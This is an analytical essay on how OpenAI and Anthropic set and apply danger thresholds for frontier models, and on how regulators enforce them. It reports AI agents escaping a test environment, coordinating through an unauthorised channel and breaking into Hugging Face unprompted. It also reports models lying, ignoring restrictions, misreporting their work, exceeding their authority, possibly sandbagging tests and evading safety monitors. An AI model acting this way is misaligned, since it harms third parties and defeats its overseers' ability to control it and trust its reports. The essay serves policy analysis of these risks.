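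By late November, OpenAI had rated at least six models Critical for cyber. GPT-6.1 Terra costs one dollar per million input tokens, and OpenAI's example of its use is entering invoices into accounting software. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* describes GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model for defenders. The findings for GPT-6.2 come from OpenAI's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and from Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest*, which covers the version for ordinary conversation.

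| Model | Announced | Levels reported | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical for cyber | Customers generally, with advanced cyber functions for selected testers |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October | Critical for cyber | Paying ChatGPT users and developers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Critical for cyber | Selected security teams |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical for cyber, High for biology and AI self-improvement | Customers generally, with reduced cyber refusals for an approved group |
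| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Critical for cyber, High for biology | Customers generally |
| GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT | November | Critical for cyber, High for biology and AI self-improvement | Paying ChatGPT users |

Once OpenAI had built safeguards for Astra, it could reuse them, so the threshold no longer delayed each new model by much. The label also became less informative. OpenAI's framework says Critical models "present severe dangers" and calls for "extreme caution". If the label also applies to a cheap model for processing invoices, it no longer shows which models need the most attention. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may need a level above Critical for cyber.

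PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objects that OpenAI put models with comparable cyber capabilities on general sale two weeks after restricting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted teams, and says banks must now assume that attackers have the same tools as defenders. This overlooks the difference between what a model can do and what its developer lets customers do with it. Most buyers of GPT-6.2 get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The objection is right only if attackers can get past those refusals, and there is some reason to worry that they can. OpenAI found that the new models resisted some jailbreaks less well than earlier models did, and it had to adjust what they refuse.

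GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. The framework requires only stronger security at that level, but OpenAI also increased its monitoring and alignment checks. The threshold therefore explains only part of what OpenAI did. The company had already become more worried about its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research didn't by itself oblige the company to pause.

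### Claude Mythos 5 and the missing specialists

A developer can also conclude that a model is dangerous but below a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

These findings are compatible because a model can help a weapons team without replacing the scarce specialists that CB-2 is about. Suppose a state's weapons programme needs five such specialists and has three. A model that makes those three twice as productive helps significantly, but if it can't do the work of the missing two, the programme still can't build the weapon and the model is below the threshold.

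This distinction makes sense for a programme that lacks specialists. But a programme that already had all five could build its weapon sooner with the same model, and CB-2 wouldn't count that as a crossing. Anthropic had also revised CB-2 by late May, only weeks before it reported on Mythos 5. The revision may have been justified, but an outsider would want to know whether the model would have crossed the earlier version of the threshold.

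Anthropic's policy doesn't generally require anyone outside the company to confirm such a finding. The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why confirmation would be useful. OpenAI's own tests found little change from GPT-6 Astra, with slightly lower scores on some of them. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but the results might also differ because each group tested different things. OpenAI kept the model at High and began preparing for a model that reaches Critical. It would have had less reason to prepare if it had relied only on its own results.

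### An attack by models below the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on tasks, had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 took part in the attack.

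OpenAI had rated Sol as High for cyber capability, and it kept that rating after the attack. The rating may still be correct, since breaking into one company doesn't show that a model could do the same to many hardened targets. But the attack shows that a model can be below Critical, the highest threshold, and still help attack a real company without anyone asking it to. A rating below Critical therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe to test.

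OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before the company uses a model rated High for cyber on a large scale internally. It is debatable whether a test with 1,200 agents counts as large-scale use. OpenAI's monitoring at the time focused on internal coding agents and the largest training runs, and it didn't cover every run in which a model could use tools. The company believes that the safeguards on its public products, which it hadn't applied to the test, would have prevented the attack.

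OpenAI had also foreseen this kind of danger. It warned in its 2025 framework that a model with High cyber abilities that can also act for a long time without human direction might get past monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments for running software). The company could then lose its ability to manage every other risk. But OpenAI classed this kind of autonomy as a subject for research and set no threshold for it.

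A better capability threshold might therefore have helped. If reaching High had triggered full monitoring during tests, OpenAI might have stopped the agents early. The company's new rule for models at least as capable as Sol works much like a threshold, but it compares a model with an earlier one instead of describing a dangerous ability. Other changes since the attack don't depend on any threshold. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access, and it monitors every internal use of its models with tools.

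### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability was only part of the cause of the attack. The agents could have stayed inside the test and failed their tasks, but they looked for another way to succeed. This tendency is separate from their skill at hacking, and a capability threshold doesn't measure it.

Signs of this tendency had appeared before the attack. In *GPT-5.6* (thezvi), Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's system card that Sol was too willing to ignore users' restrictions and sometimes lied. OpenAI placed Sol below the Critical threshold in the same card.

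Without safeguards, the chance that a model causes harm on its own initiative is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. When a person deliberately misuses the model, only the chance of success matters, because the person supplies the intention. The table below compares two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to attack without being asked | 56% of runs | 0.1% of runs |
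| Succeeds when it tries | 10% | 90% |
| Harm on its own initiative | 5.6% of runs | 0.09% of runs |
| Success for an attacker who controls it | 10% | 90% |

Model A is about 62 times as dangerous when left alone, but model B is nine times as useful to an attacker. A capability threshold would identify model B as more dangerous.

OpenAI's models may show the same pattern. In the company's tests on very hard hacking tasks, Sol often tried to attack systems outside its target, while the more capable Astra never did.

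A developer could also set a threshold for tendencies. In a similar test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its bounds 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for its predecessor. Even the higher rate might not be enough for a test as large as the one in July. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.07 per cent chance of leaving its bounds, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.9993¹²⁰⁰, or about 57 per cent. The agents in July also communicated with each other, so one agent's misbehaviour could have spread. But tests like this are designed to tempt the model, so ordinary tasks should lead to fewer attempts.

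Tendencies are harder to test than capabilities, partly because capable models may be better at hiding them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. It also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra succeeded when OpenAI told it to do badly on tests without being noticed, and it could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

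The lower number of flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that the monitors miss more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's other tests support the first explanation, and most of its evidence of evasion comes from cases where it told the model to evade monitoring. But in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitoring. A threshold for this ability would be useful because a developer whose model crossed it would know to stop relying on written reasoning as evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI's framework lists related abilities for research but sets no threshold for them.

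### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it had become more prone to exceeding its authority, either by going ahead without asking permission or by using outside tools that might be unsafe.

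Capability doesn't explain the decision, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, a model at the Critical level, and could have applied the same safeguards to its successor. The company also said the decision was separate from its pause in training that month, which came after an agent escaped its internet restrictions.

A threshold may still have contributed indirectly. Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are sufficient, and it can do so by arguing that the model shows very few signs of deception. That argument would have been much weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI hasn't said this was why it withheld the model, and there is also an ordinary commercial explanation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal practice for a model that wouldn't have been good for users. The previous Astra was also less than a month old,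 so the company lost less by waiting than it would have at another time.

OpenAI hasn't published a limit on how deceptive a model may be. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, although both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This may have been much less serious than the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. A published limit would have let outsiders check whether the company treated the two cases consistently.

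OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases for training. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its guidelines, staff should record their objections before a training run, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist should approve it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Mowshowitz would like the board and ordinary technical staff to be able to veto a run as well. This process can address both capabilities and tendencies, but it leaves the decision with the company.

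### Who can make a developer keep its word

California's SB 53 was the first state law in the United States to regulate the developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert* (2025). It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But it doesn't set a capability threshold for all developers. This gives companies a legal reason to promise less, because a company that promises to stop at a certain level can break the law by continuing, while one that promises only to consider its options can't.

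Enforcement may also depend on which document contains the promise. OpenAI's rule to halt development is in its Preparedness Framework, but the document it wrote to comply with SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI broke the rule, a court might first have to decide whether the rule was part of the framework enforceable under SB 53.

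The EU has stronger powers under the AI Act. The European Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the code of practice still define their own risk tiers. But the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could object to tiers that were too lax.

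In California's largest case so far, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and of creating a public nuisance through unsafe testing. The state can win on either claim without showing that a model had reached the High or Critical capability threshold.

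According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The penalties alone might not worry OpenAI much. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, one per incident. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change its practices would probably matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force the company to monitor its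 models and secure its testing environments. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards, but a court order would prevent it from weakening them again when competition increased.

The federal government plans to use a shared threshold. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the agency will use a classified benchmark. Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release.

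Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to do badly on the test, and it lets the government use what it knows about real attackers without revealing it. But the public can't check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use the order's process for choosing early users against companies in conflict with the administration.

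Crossing this threshold also has few formal consequences. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval, so a developer can decline to take part. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, praised the shorter period because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases".

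The government's informal influence may be greater than the order suggests. Mowshowitz wrote that when OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6, only customers whom the White House had specifically approved could use it. If so, officials were controlling access to a model that OpenAI had placed below its Critical threshold, and they had not published a threshold of their own.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could eventually agree on and publish shared thresholds. Newman and colleagues argued in 2025 that industry bodies aren't necessarily independent when frontier developers provide nearly all their funding. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them, as regulators do for food and medicines.
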